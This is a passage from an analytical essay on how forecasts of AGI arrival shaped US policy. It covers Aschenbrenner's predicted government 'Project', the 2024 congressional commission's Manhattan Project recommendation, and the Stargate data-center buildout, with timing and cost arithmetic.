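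Aschenbrenner also gives a slower schedule, in case the last tenth of a researcher's job is hard to automate. AI would speed up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027 and by more than three times in 2027 or 2028. The tenfold acceleration and superintelligence would come in 2028 or 2029. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the amount of thinking AI models can do grows more than twentyfold a year, and that AI could overtake all human researchers even if improvements slowed to half their current rate. Slower growth may well delay the acceleration rather than prevent it, but the delay matters in Aschenbrenner's scenario because the government has to act at a particular time.

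### The Project

Aschenbrenner presents the government's effort, which he calls "The Project", mainly as a prediction and only partly as a recommendation. He compares it to the spring of 2020, when Washington went within weeks from ignoring the coronavirus to spending more than 10 percent of GDP on it. He expects AI to beat PhDs at raw problem-solving in 2025 or 2026. He expects officials to become frightened in 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI helps a novice make a biological weapon or after somebody discovers Chinese spies in the laboratories, and The Project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028.

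Aschenbrenner's other precedent is the atomic bomb program, including its delays. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and the full program did not begin until December 1941. It began once most of the scientists believed that a bomb was near, and he thinks a consensus about AGI will have the same effect. His prediction therefore depends on when AGI arrives, because if AI stopped improving in 2026, the consensus would not form and the Project would not begin.

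He doesn't insist on nationalization. The government might set up a joint venture with the AI companies and cloud providers, under contracts like those it has with Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The Senate might confirm the senior officials, and allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would contribute expertise and chips. He notes that the private sector would have a larger role than in any previous project to build weapons of mass destruction.

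He wants the government in charge mostly for reasons of control. He thinks no private company can keep out Chinese intelligence once stealing a model becomes its top priority. He doesn't want chief executives to command what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world. He also doubts that competing companies would slow down if the systems began to look dangerous, or that ordinary regulation could keep up with events that change every week.

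Speed is a much smaller part of the case, and his dates give the government little time to speed up the work. If AGI arrives in 2027 and The Project starts between late 2026 and 2028, the companies will have finished or nearly finished before the government can organize itself. With the 18-month set-up time used as an example earlier, a project that started in December 2026 would deliver nothing until June 2028. The companies also may not need government money, since he expects private investment in AI to exceed $1 trillion a year by 2027, about 3 percent of US GDP.

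Aschenbrenner recognizes part of this difficulty in Situational Awareness. He would prefer the government to start a couple of years before the acceleration, to leave time to secure and merge the laboratories. He still gives the head of The Project the job of building AGI fast. On his own timetable, companies would already have built AGI, and the main job would be to guard it and manage the jump to superintelligence, which might take another year or more. Someone could reject his 2027 date and still accept his reasons for public control, but would have less cause to hurry.

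### Two months or two years

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that the United States needs a lead of about two years over China, and that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. He imagines the United States pausing for six months during the acceleration to make sure it can control its systems. That pause would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, but it is three times as long as a two-month lead.

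He thought the United States was well ahead in 2024 but could easily lose its lead. China could make chips good enough for AI, at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance, and in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has. He guessed that better American algorithms might soon give the same advantage as a cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. If computing power grows by half an order of magnitude a year, that advantage equals two to four years of growth. A spy could eliminate it, because the main ideas could be explained in an hour's phone call.

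Two years is also roughly the lead he needs for his military argument. In the 1991 Gulf War, his example, a US-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and concludes that a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. At ten times the normal speed, 20 to 30 years of progress would take two to three years, which is consistent with his estimate.

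He also says that a lead of only months might be enough, but the comparison does not support this further claim. At ten times the normal speed, two months would bring 20 months of ordinary progress. To gain 20 years in two months, military technology would have to advance 120 times as fast as usual.

The Gulf War also shows only what better weapons can do after an army has built them and learned to use them, whereas superintelligence would start with designs. Aschenbrenner replies that automated researchers would soon solve robotics and that robot factories would then multiply, but he allows that robots might cause a few years of delay. If they did, a rival two months behind would have its own superintelligence before the leader had re-equipped its forces. He answers that the first superintelligences might win by hacking, or with small swarms of drones aimed at enemy leaders, but he gives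 no historical example of either.

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome those too, by using better sensors to find submarines, sabotaging launchers with tiny drones and building thousands of interceptors for each missile. Most of this work would again be manufacturing and deployment, and nearly all of it would have to succeed on the first attempt.

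### "Manhattan Projects" for the military

Six weeks after the essays appeared, the Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) reported that allies of Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, were drafting an executive order on AI. The order would launch several "Manhattan Projects" in military technology and call for an immediate review of regulations that the drafters considered needless and burdensome. It would also create industry-led agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. The Benton Institute's summary, *Trump allies draft AI order to launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for defense*, mentions a section called "Make America First in AI" and contrasts the plan with President Biden's 2023 order, which relied on emergency powers.

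The measures in these reports include no date for AGI and don't depend on one. Better drones and targeting software are useful to an army whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2060, and a company that dislikes a regulation will want it repealed in either case. The plan for a series of projects also suggests ordinary weapons development under the Manhattan Project name, because a government that expected one invention to decide the balance of power would have reason to concentrate on it, as Aschenbrenner wanted.

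## The congressional commission's Manhattan Project recommendation, November 2024

In November 2024, four months after the draft order for military "Manhattan Projects" became public, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) proposed one for AGI. Congress created the commission in October 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security. It reports every year and recommends laws, but it can't fund or start programs. All 12 members voted for USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which contains 32 recommendations. They marked ten as the most important and listed the AGI program first.

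### Contracts and a DX rating

The commission recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem". The recommendation doesn't set a budget, include safety measures or name an agency to run the program. It is much milder than the project Aschenbrenner predicted, because the companies would keep their own laboratories and work under contract.

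The Pentagon can give orders for approved programs one of two priority ratings, DO or DX. A supplier generally has to accept a rated order for something it normally sells. If it can't deliver every order on time, it must fill rated orders before unrated ones, and DX orders before DO orders. The supplier puts the same rating on its own orders for parts, so the priority passes down the supply chain.

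Suppose a factory makes 100 large transformers a year, and electric utilities have already ordered the next two years' output. If a data center places a DX order for 30, the factory has to fill that order first, so the utilities get 70 this year instead of 100. The data center may open two years sooner, but the factory makes no more transformers than before.

The DX rating could therefore bring AGI forward only if equipment shortages were delaying it. The rating also has no legal force over foreign suppliers such as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips used for AI. The term "ecosystem" is broad enough that it could cover every AI company, and if all their orders had a DX rating, they would get priority over utilities' orders but not over each other's.

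Both measures make more sense if AGI arrives soon. Moving ahead in a queue saves a year or two, which matters less over a decade because manufacturers could build more factories in that time. Federal multiyear contracts ordinarily run for up to five years, which would cover an arrival around 2030. But the Pentagon also uses such contracts to buy aircraft, so their length isn't a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

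The earlier example, which used invented numbers for a program that takes 18 months to set up and then saves 12, roughly shows which AGI dates would have made the commission's advice urgent. If Congress had funded such a program from October 2025, the start of a budget year, instead of waiting another year, the earlier start would have helped only if AGI was coming between April 2027 and April 2029. Contracts with existing companies might take less time to set up, which would move both dates earlier.

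### No forecast

The commission did not predict when AGI would arrive. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, all in sections recommending the program. The relevant chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, opens with findings about AI chips, cloud computing, models and data, none of which mentions AGI. The recommendation does not cite Aschenbrenner's essays, which appeared four months before the report's cutoff date of October 11, or any other forecast.

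The chapter drew partly on a hearing in February 2024. The transcript, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), lists three panels, which covered Chinese information technology in the United States, the Chinese military's use of AI and quantum technology, and commercial uses of emerging technologies. None was devoted to AGI. Ngor Luong, a witness from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), discussed investment in Chinese AI, the main institutions behind it and how China governs the technology, according to the testimony CSET published. The transcript does not list Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who later proposed the AGI program, as a member, so he had probably not joined yet.

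Commissioner Jacob Helberg, who co-chaired the hearing, argued for staying ahead of China. He pointed out that China has about four times as many people as the United States. If it became equally productive, he argued, it could have four times the GDP and perhaps four times the military, so parity in technology would mean that the West was losing. His argument supports leading in every technology indefinitely, whether or not anyone ever builds AGI, and gives no reason to expect AGI soon.

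Helberg came closest to giving a date when he warned against underestimating how far intelligence would change military power "in the decade ahead". He described AI as a factory for intelligence that could find weaknesses in software or locate tanks in satellite images. His forecast, like the one behind the 2021 commission's "AI-ready" target, was about useful military AI rather than AGI.

### First to acquire and first to exploit

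According to the chapter's abstract, whichever country leads in key technologies, particularly those with first-mover advantages, will tip the balance of power and benefit economically far into the century. This is a general reason to hurry, which the chapter applies to AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries together.

Batteries are an awkward example of first-mover advantage. Sony, a Japanese company, brought the first lithium-ion battery to market in 1991, but by 2024 the commission found that China had a sizable advantage at every stage of the battery supply chain, which it had gained by manufacturing batteries cheaply and in huge numbers. AGI might work differently, for example if the first AGI could quickly design better ones, as Aschenbrenner expected. But the commission didn't make that argument in its recommendation, and without it, "first-mover advantage" could mean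 no more than a head start in a market.

Helberg gave a slightly different reason when the report came out. Reuters' Anna Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, quoted him as saying that countries "first to exploit periods of rapid technological change" often shift the balance of power. A country can acquire a technology first and still be slow to exploit it. If exploiting it matters most, training soldiers, changing how companies work and building power stations may matter more than owning the first AGI. Helberg cited faster permits for data centers as an example of how public-private partnerships could help, and these would be useful whatever year AGI arrives.

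Lovely's article also includes a reply by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who asked what the United States would do after winning. If it had AGI a year before China, and the Chinese government responded with its own crash program, the United States could try to sabotage that program, sell China access, or enjoy a year of fast growth and then lose its monopoly. The commission's recommendation goes no further than "acquiring" AGI. That would be enough for a program like Apollo, whose goal was the landing itself, but AGI is supposed to be valuable for what its owner does next.

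The third premise for a national project, that a rival is close, also looks weaker in the chapter than in the recommendation. The commission called the United States and China "neck-and-neck" across emerging technologies as a group. On AI, it found that the United States led in models and total computing power and, with its allies, had an advantage in advanced chips. It described China's success in AI as mixed. These findings don't suggest that China was about to reach AGI first, though even a small US lead can be worth protecting.

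### Assuming a surprise

Helberg, who was also an adviser to the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely objected that nothing in the report supported this. The chapter's main findings bear him out, since they describe Chinese AI for economic growth, unmanned vehicles, military decision-making and "cognitive warfare", and many Chinese efforts to develop advanced models. A country can do all of that without trying to build AGI. Lovely didn't claim to know that China was not racing, only that good evidence would have belonged in the report. (The independent evidence on China's aims comes in a later section.)

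The commissioners may have seen evidence they couldn't publish, since they received classified briefings and the report has a classified annex. But Kuiken's account of how he made the case suggests that it didn't depend on secret evidence. He told Axios (2025) in February 2025 that when he first proposed the program, he asked the other commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time. He didn't want to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than they had thought.

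The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model a few weeks before the interview, and the model's quality had surprised many Americans. Kuiken drew the same lesson in May, when The Washington Times (2025) reported him saying that Americans should always assume China's best work is "behind the curtain".

Lovely compares the commission's warning to the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, American defense officials and politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military buildup. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

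The comparison shows that a false belief about a rival can be expensive, but it doesn't show that the belief about China is false. Kuiken's worry also has a precedent, since intelligence agencies have underestimated rivals as well as overestimated them. In July 1949, the CIA thought the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

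They found out about these two because satellites can photograph missile sites and aircraft can collect fallout. An AGI program is harder to spot, since a data center looks much the same from above whether its owner is training AGI or running chatbots. This gives Kuiken a fair reason to allow for surprises, but it also means that a government following his rule might never learn that it was wrong. Whether China published weak models or strong ones, the government would assume it was hiding better ones.

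A more modest response to the same worry would have been for Congress to ask the intelligence agencies what they knew about Chinese AGI work and how much they would be likely to miss. This would have cost a small fraction of a Manhattan-scale program. The AGI recommendation contains no such request, although USCC's *Recommendations*, the list on its website, asks for a classified assessment, due within 180 days, of how well the agencies could detect that China was preparing for imminent conflict.

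Kuiken explained how the program would work more clearly than why it was needed so soon. He expected contracts with AI companies, and said that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also been contracts with industry. This is largely right. DuPont, for example, built the plutonium plant at Hanford, but the Army owned the plant and decided what it would make. When Axios asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged that there were risks and said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one. That preference assumes that AGI can be controlled, which is what Axios had asked about.

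Commissioner Randall Schriver said he would worry more about complacency while China surged ahead. He also thought the DeepSeek news was well timed, because the new administration was considering tighter export controls. Such controls slow a rival, and a government can want them without planning to build AGI itself.

### Two readings of the goal

The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Lovely thinks this makes the goal unclear, because matching people and surpassing the smartest of them are different achievements. Read strictly, the definition is consistent, because a system must meet both conditions and any system that meets the harder one also meets the easier one. The goal would then be close to superintelligence.

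But "would surpass" could also be a prediction that a system as good as humans will soon become better than all of them. Errors in the drafting make it hard to be confident in either reading. On the commission's website, the same sentence has "usurp" where the printed report has "surpass". Lovely also found references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI, a company, as a model. These errors suggest that few AI specialists checked the text, though they don't make the program a bad idea.

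The two readings lead to different conclusions about timing. Aschenbrenner's date for AGI, the end of 2027, falls between April 2027 and April 2029, the window in which an immediate start could help. His date for superintelligence, 2030, falls outside that window, so Congress could have waited a year without losing anything. Two members of Congress could therefore have accepted the same forecast but disagreed about whether to vote for the money because they read the definition differently.

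### What became of the recommendation

In February 2025, the commissioners were still circulating the report among lawmakers and officials, while Congress was busy with budget reconciliation. Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up but mentioned no bill for an AGI program. Congress had not created such a program by the time the commission reported again in November 2025.

The AGI program does not appear among the public items in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025). The first item would merge the offices that enforce export controls and sanctions. Another would require companies to rent certain advanced chips to Chinese customers through the cloud instead of selling them. The commission classified the eighth item, on competition with China in advanced technology, so that item may include the AGI program. But if the commissioners still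 expected AGI within a few years, they had a strong reason to repeat the request publicly, since they had listed it first in 2024 and Congress had not met it.

The new list does contain a national race with a deadline, but in quantum computing. "Quantum First" by 2030 shows how much more the commission could have said about AGI:

| | AGI program, 2024 | "Quantum First", 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None | 2030 |
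| Goal | AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task | An advantage in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science |
| Why coming first matters | Only the chapter's general reasoning about key technologies | Much of the world relies on public-key encryption, which a quantum computer could break |
| What China is doing | Nothing in the recommendation | The commission "presumes" that China is racing, and thinks it is probably hiding its best work |

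In the quantum case, the commission admitted that it was assuming China was racing, much as Kuiken had asked his colleagues to assume about AI. The advantage of being first is also clear, since whoever could break the encryption first could read other people's secrets. The 2030 date is less well supported. The commission set it as a target for getting there before any adversary, but did not estimate when an adversary would.

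The AGI definition lasted longer than the program. In March 2026, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the commission, repeated it word for word in a glossary. Ngor Luong, by then a senior policy analyst there, contrasted it with a Chinese term that English speakers often translate as "artificial general intelligence". She explains that the term means broadly capable AI and does not imply human-level ability. China's policy for such systems is to use them to raise manufacturing productivity and to adapt models to particular industries.

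In her account, China hopes to lead through widespread adoption rather than a single breakthrough model. Chinese companies give models away or sell them cheaply, factories and robots use them, and the data from that use improves the next models. She leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or adopted it because American export controls limit its supply of chips. Either way, the strategy is hard to reconcile with Helberg's description of a country racing toward AGI. If she is right, an American crash program might produce the first AGI and still do little about Chinese factories, unless that AGI gave its owner a large enough advantage to make the factories irrelevant.

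By the time the commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on November 18, 2026, Schriver had become chair and Kuiken vice chair. One chapter is about China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to model weights. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, described AI, chips and data security as the focus of the commission's 30 recommendations. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *美國會報告：中國結合多重手段 加大對台施壓* (2026) mentioned proposals to protect sensitive data, strengthen chip production and help Taiwan resist Chinese pressure. The Taiwanese article didn't mention an AGI program, but three examples are too few to show whether Kuiken's idea was among the 30 recommendations.

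## AGI claims in the case for Stargate, January 2025

Congress never funded the commission's race to AGI, but two months after the report was published, private companies announced spending on the scale of a national project. On January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office, President Trump introduced Stargate at the White House, a new company that would build data centers for OpenAI. Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle, and Sam Altman of OpenAI joined him there to announce it.

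According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), Stargate intended to invest $500 billion in the United States over four years and to start spending $100 billion of it immediately. The first investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and Masayoshi Son became chairman. Arm, Microsoft and Nvidia joined as technology partners. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI announces The Stargate Project* reported that OpenAI would be the only user of the data centers.

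The government announced no money for the project. According to the official transcript, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), Trump promised emergency declarations and permission for companies to generate electricity at their own sites. Ellison told Trump that the project "would simply be impossible" without him. But Ellison also mentioned that ten buildings were already going up in Abilene, Texas, so the work must have begun under President Biden. The name was already in use in March 2024, when The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate, which might open in 2028.

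Son explained the $500 billion by recounting his bargaining with Trump. He said he had visited Trump in December and promised to invest $100 billion, Trump had told him to "go for $200", and now he had come back with $500 billion. Trump counted the earlier pledge separately. Son told Trump he hoped to invest the whole sum within four years, "within your term". Nobody at the event said how much computing power AGI would take, or how the $500 billion related to it.

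### What the four speakers promised

| Speaker | AGI or superintelligence | Jobs | Medicine | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Nothing | "over 100,000 American jobs almost immediately" | Asked Altman how AI would help against cancer and other diseases | "China is a competitor, and others are competitors" |
| Ellison | Nothing | Nothing | A cancer vaccine for each patient, made in about 48 hours | Nothing |
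| Son | AGI is coming "very, very soon", and superintelligence after it | Nothing | Nothing specific | Nothing |
| Altman | Glad "for AGI to get built here" | "hundreds of thousands of jobs" | Cures "at an unprecedented rate" | Nothing |

Only Son and Altman mentioned AGI at the event. Trump was the only speaker to mention China, and he said that these investments would normally have gone there or to other countries. He did not say that China was close to AGI or that coming second would be dangerous. So nobody at the event made the full argument for a national project, which is that AGI will arrive soon, that it will give whoever builds it first a decisive advantage, and that a rival is close behind. Trump had little need to make that argument because he was not asking Congress for money.

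OpenAI's written statement described Stargate as a "strategic capability" that would protect the national security of America and its allies, and as a critical step on the path to AGI. It gave no date for AGI.

### The dates Altman and Son gave

Altman had been more specific elsewhere. In a September 2024 essay, he wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Two thousand days from the essay is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. In a Bloomberg Businessweek interview published in early January 2025, he said that AGI would probably arrive during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He roughly defined AGI as a system that can do what very skilled people in important jobs can do, and admitted that this left open whether it had to do the whole job.

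That definition is looser than one that requires AI to match people at nearly every cognitive task. It also differs from OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could do the work of a very good programmer without meeting the charter's standard.

Altman also played down AGI. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, he guessed that it would come sooner and matter much less than most people thought. The day before the White House event, he told his followers on X to cut their expectations a hundredfold, because OpenAI had not built AGI and would not release it the next month. These remarks don't contradict a forecast of AGI by 2029, but if AGI will matter much less than people think, there is less reason to hurry.

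Son moved his date for AGI closer as his plans grew. In June 2024, he expected AI one to ten times as smart as humans by 2030, and superintelligence 10,000 times as smart by 2035. By October, he predicted AGI within two to three years. In February 2025, two weeks after the Stargate announcement, he said it would come sooner than that. He did not explain how to measure 10,000 times a human's intelligence, and neither he nor Altman gave a numerical probability.

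### Three reasons to build a data center

The case for Stargate combined three claims:

- AGI is near, and building it will take this much computing power.
- Customers want more of the AI products that companies already sell.
- The United States needs the data centers on its own soil, whatever happens with AGI.

A later arrival of AGI would affect these claims very differently. The cost of one Stargate site roughly indicates how much. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) estimates that a data center under construction in Milam County, Texas, will use 857 megawatts and cost $32.5 billion.

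Suppose a company had decided in January 2025 to build a similar data center, which took three years to open and then lost all its value evenly over the next five. The five-year figure is only an assumption. The building and power lines should last longer, but most of the money goes on equipment, and newer chips soon make old ones uneconomic.

| AGI arrives in January of | Value left in the data center | Loss of value before AGI arrives |
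|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Not open yet | None |
| 2028 | $32.5 billion | None |
| 2029 | $26 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2031 | $13 billion | $19.5 billion |
| 2033 | Nothing | $32.5 billion |
| 2040 | Nothing | $32.5 billion |

If the only reason to build the data center is to reach AGI, it is useful only if AGI arrives between 2028 and 2033, preferably early in that period. Altman's forecast of AGI by January 2029 falls near the start. His longer guess for superintelligence, December 2032, is about a month before the equipment becomes worthless. Son told Trump that AGI was "not the goal" and that superintelligence would follow, which he expected by 2035. If it took that long, the company would have to replace everything inside the building first. Stargate's first chips could help with Son's goal only indirectly, for example if they were used to build an AGI that then did research.

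Customer demand can justify the same data center in any row of the table. If customers pay enough each year to cover running costs and the $6.5 billion loss of value, with some profit, the owner doesn't need AGI. Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, defended her company's spending this way in June 2025. RCR Wireless' *That $30 billion a year Oracle deal?* (2025) quotes her as saying, "We don't build unless we've got orders for our capacity to be built out."

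But within weeks, news outlets identified OpenAI as the customer behind a new Oracle contract worth $30 billion a year. The order shows that OpenAI expects to need the capacity, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's customers will pay for it. If OpenAI ordered it partly because Altman expected AGI, Oracle's case also depended on his forecast, whether or not Catz shared it.

If models stop improving, AGI will arrive later and demand may also fall short, because fewer new customers will sign up. The demand argument is therefore most likely to hold despite a late AGI if models keep getting more useful.

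The claim that the country needs the data centers whatever happens also doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, since an army or a hospital can use ordinary AI. But it doesn't establish how many data centers are enough, and would support $50 billion of construction as well as $500 billion. The spending would also recur as the chips wore out. At the Milam site's price, 10 gigawatts would cost about $380 billion and lose about $76 billion in value each year. The argument also fits poorly with facilities that only one company would use, and OpenAI's announcement did not set aside any of the capacity for the government.

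### Data centers on federal land

A week before the Stargate event, Biden had issued an order that did attach public conditions to private data centers. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) would let companies lease federal land for data centers capable of developing the most advanced AI models. They would pay all the costs, including a market rent and the government's environmental reviews, and supply enough new clean power to match their electricity use hour by hour. They would work with the government's AI Safety Institute on testing models for security risks, and sell the government access to models on terms at least as good as market rates.

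The Defense and Energy departments each had until February 28, 2025, to identify at least three sites, if possible, and until June 30 to announce the winning companies. The aim was to have permits by the end of 2025, start construction by January 1, 2026, and run at full capacity by December 31, 2027. That deadline was just under three years after the order, about the same time as in the example above.

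Biden did not mention AGI when he stated the order's purpose. He wanted to keep adversaries from using "powerful future systems" against the United States, to avoid depending on other countries' infrastructure, and to stay ahead of competitors who were already racing to develop and adopt AI. *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order* (Biden, 2025) added clean energy and computing capacity for startups. None of these reasons connects the end of 2027 to AGI, although that is also Aschenbrenner's date for it. The order defined a "frontier" data center by comparison with the best models of the day, so the term would have kept its meaning even if AGI were decades away.

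A reporter at the Stargate event asked whether Trump would rescind the order. Trump replied, "No, I wouldn't do that", because he liked the idea of opening federal land. He revoked the order six months later, five months before construction was due to start. The replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), kept the offer of federal land but removed the construction dates and the clean-power condition. It also required the commerce secretary to start a financial support initiative, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. Projects could qualify by committing at least $500 million or adding more than 100 megawatts of demand.

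One clause limited environmental review by having officials presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost gave the government no substantial control over it. Such aid alone would therefore not trigger a review under the main environmental law. Another clause planned for wildlife reviews covering ten years of construction, a period better suited to a growing industry than to a sprint to AGI during Trump's term. Trump gave his reasons as manufacturing, technological dominance, national security and prosperity, again without mentioning AGI.

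One project on federal land has a much later target date than Biden wanted. Kimani (2026), in *Brookfield, NextEra To Build $100 Billion AI Hub*, describes a plan for a 1.8-gigawatt data center campus at a former uranium enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky. Private investors would build it in phases, with a target of 2032. If AGI arrived by the end of Trump's term, much of the campus might open too late to help develop AGI but could still help run it.

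### Gigawatts on paper and in Texas

The Stargate announcement gave no figure for electrical power. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) described the January commitment as $500 billion for 10 gigawatts. By then, OpenAI used the name "Stargate" for its whole infrastructure effort, including its existing deals with the cloud company CoreWeave, rather than just for the new company. This wider definition made the target easier to reach, and part of the growth in Stargate's capacity came from the change in what OpenAI counted.

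In September 2025, the partners added five sites. According to SoftBank Group's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate* (2025), this brought planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts and planned investment to more than $400 billion over three years. The partners expected to secure the full 10 gigawatts by the end of the year. By April 2026, OpenAI claimed in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed 10 gigawatts, a commitment it had originally set for 2029.

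"Securing" capacity means signing contracts for it. Also in April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that 0.6 gigawatts were operating, all in Abilene. Six other US sites were under construction, and it projected more than 9 gigawatts in total by 2029. So fifteen months after the announcement, about 6 percent of the promised capacity was running. That is far less than the claim about 10 gigawatts suggests, though not necessarily a sign of failure, since large data centers take years to build.

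Oracle announced that Abilene was nearly complete by November 2026 and that OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model there (CNA, *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*). Oracle expected to receive new Nvidia equipment within weeks for the next big campus, in Shackelford County, Texas. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reported that the state had just approved 620 gas engines to power that campus. An earlier permit for 210 engines had covered less than half of what the campus needed.

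OpenAI's spending plans grew faster than its construction. In November 2025, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, the company gave investors a figure of around $600 billion, but only to 2030. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported an increase in July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, gives a higher figure from a presentation that month, 43 percent above February's. In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company, which would by itself match the entire commitment for 2029, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

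### From building AGI to delivering it

AGI remained part of the justification, but its role changed. In January 2025, Stargate was presented as a step toward AGI. The July 2025 announcement did not mention AGI and instead cited jobs, American leadership and "the benefits of AI". AGI returned in April 2026, when OpenAI described Stargate as the computing power needed "to deliver the benefits of AGI broadly and reliably". The same paragraph also cited accelerating demand from consumers, businesses, developers and governments.

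With this new wording, an early arrival of AGI weakens the case less. A data center that opens after AGI arrives is too late to help create it but could still help run it, and running AGI for hundreds of millions of people could take more computing power than creating it. In the table above, the data center would no longer be too late if AGI arrived in 2027. Arrival in 2040 would still be a problem, because the chips would have worn out before there was any AGI to run.

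The companies could defend most of the construction without settling when AGI would arrive. Hess described the July increase as an attempt to give OpenAI's models an edge amid intense competition for computing power. A company can fear losing customers to a rival next year whether it expects AGI in 2028 or 2048. At the Abilene event in September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz applied the competition argument to countries, promising that "America will beat China in the race for AI". Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) presented the event as an attempt to counter critics, many of whom had doubts about money.

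### Who pays

Doubts about Stargate began within hours of the White House event. CBS News' *Trump announces up to $500 billion in private sector AI infrastructure investment* (2025) noted that Elon Musk, who ran a competing AI company and was advising Trump, questioned the size of the investment. Musk wrote on X that the partners didn't have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that this was wrong and invited him to visit the first site, in Texas, where work was under way. A visit would have shown that the partners could pay for some buildings, but it wouldn't have settled whether they had $500 billion. Just Security questioned whether there was enough demand for investment on that scale.

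Lenders also became wary. According to Kimani, banks spent more than six months trying to sell $38 billion of construction debt for campuses in Texas and Wisconsin, and had to offer a discount. Investors disliked depending so heavily on a single tenant. In July 2026, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one notch above junk because of its spending on data centers. OpenAI had paused a separate Stargate project in Britain that April, blaming electricity prices and uncertain regulation.

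Oracle said in November 2026 that it had all the financing it needed for its OpenAI contract. Infobae's *Oracle asegura que tiene fondos para cumplir su contrato* (2026) puts the contract's value at $300 billion over five years. Oracle had just raised $20 billion, half in shares and half in debt, after selling $20 billion of shares earlier in its financial year. It was also counting on supplier credit, customer-provided equipment, and advance payments. It expected that, starting in the second half of its 2028 financial year, its operations would bring in more cash than it spent.

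This is a good answer to whether Oracle can build the data centers, but not to whether OpenAI can pay for them. The contract averages $60 billion a year, and Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари* cites an earlier forecast that OpenAI's 2026 revenue would be about $35 billion. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that the company expects $105 billion in revenue in 2027. Even then, the contract's average annual cost would take 57 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

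OpenAI therefore still needs investors. The same report puts its cash use at $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. By December, according to Denar, it was seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after earlier hoping for at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. The $20 billion would cover half of its expected cash use in 2027. If some of those investors are paying for the prospect of AGI and lose confidence in early dates, construction could slow, which could delay AGI.

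### Forecasters with something to sell

Altman and Son both stood to gain if others believed AGI was near. Altman needed money for computing power, and Son was raising and investing it. An early date makes both men's requests for money more urgent. It also gives a president who expects AGI during his term more reason to hurry permits.

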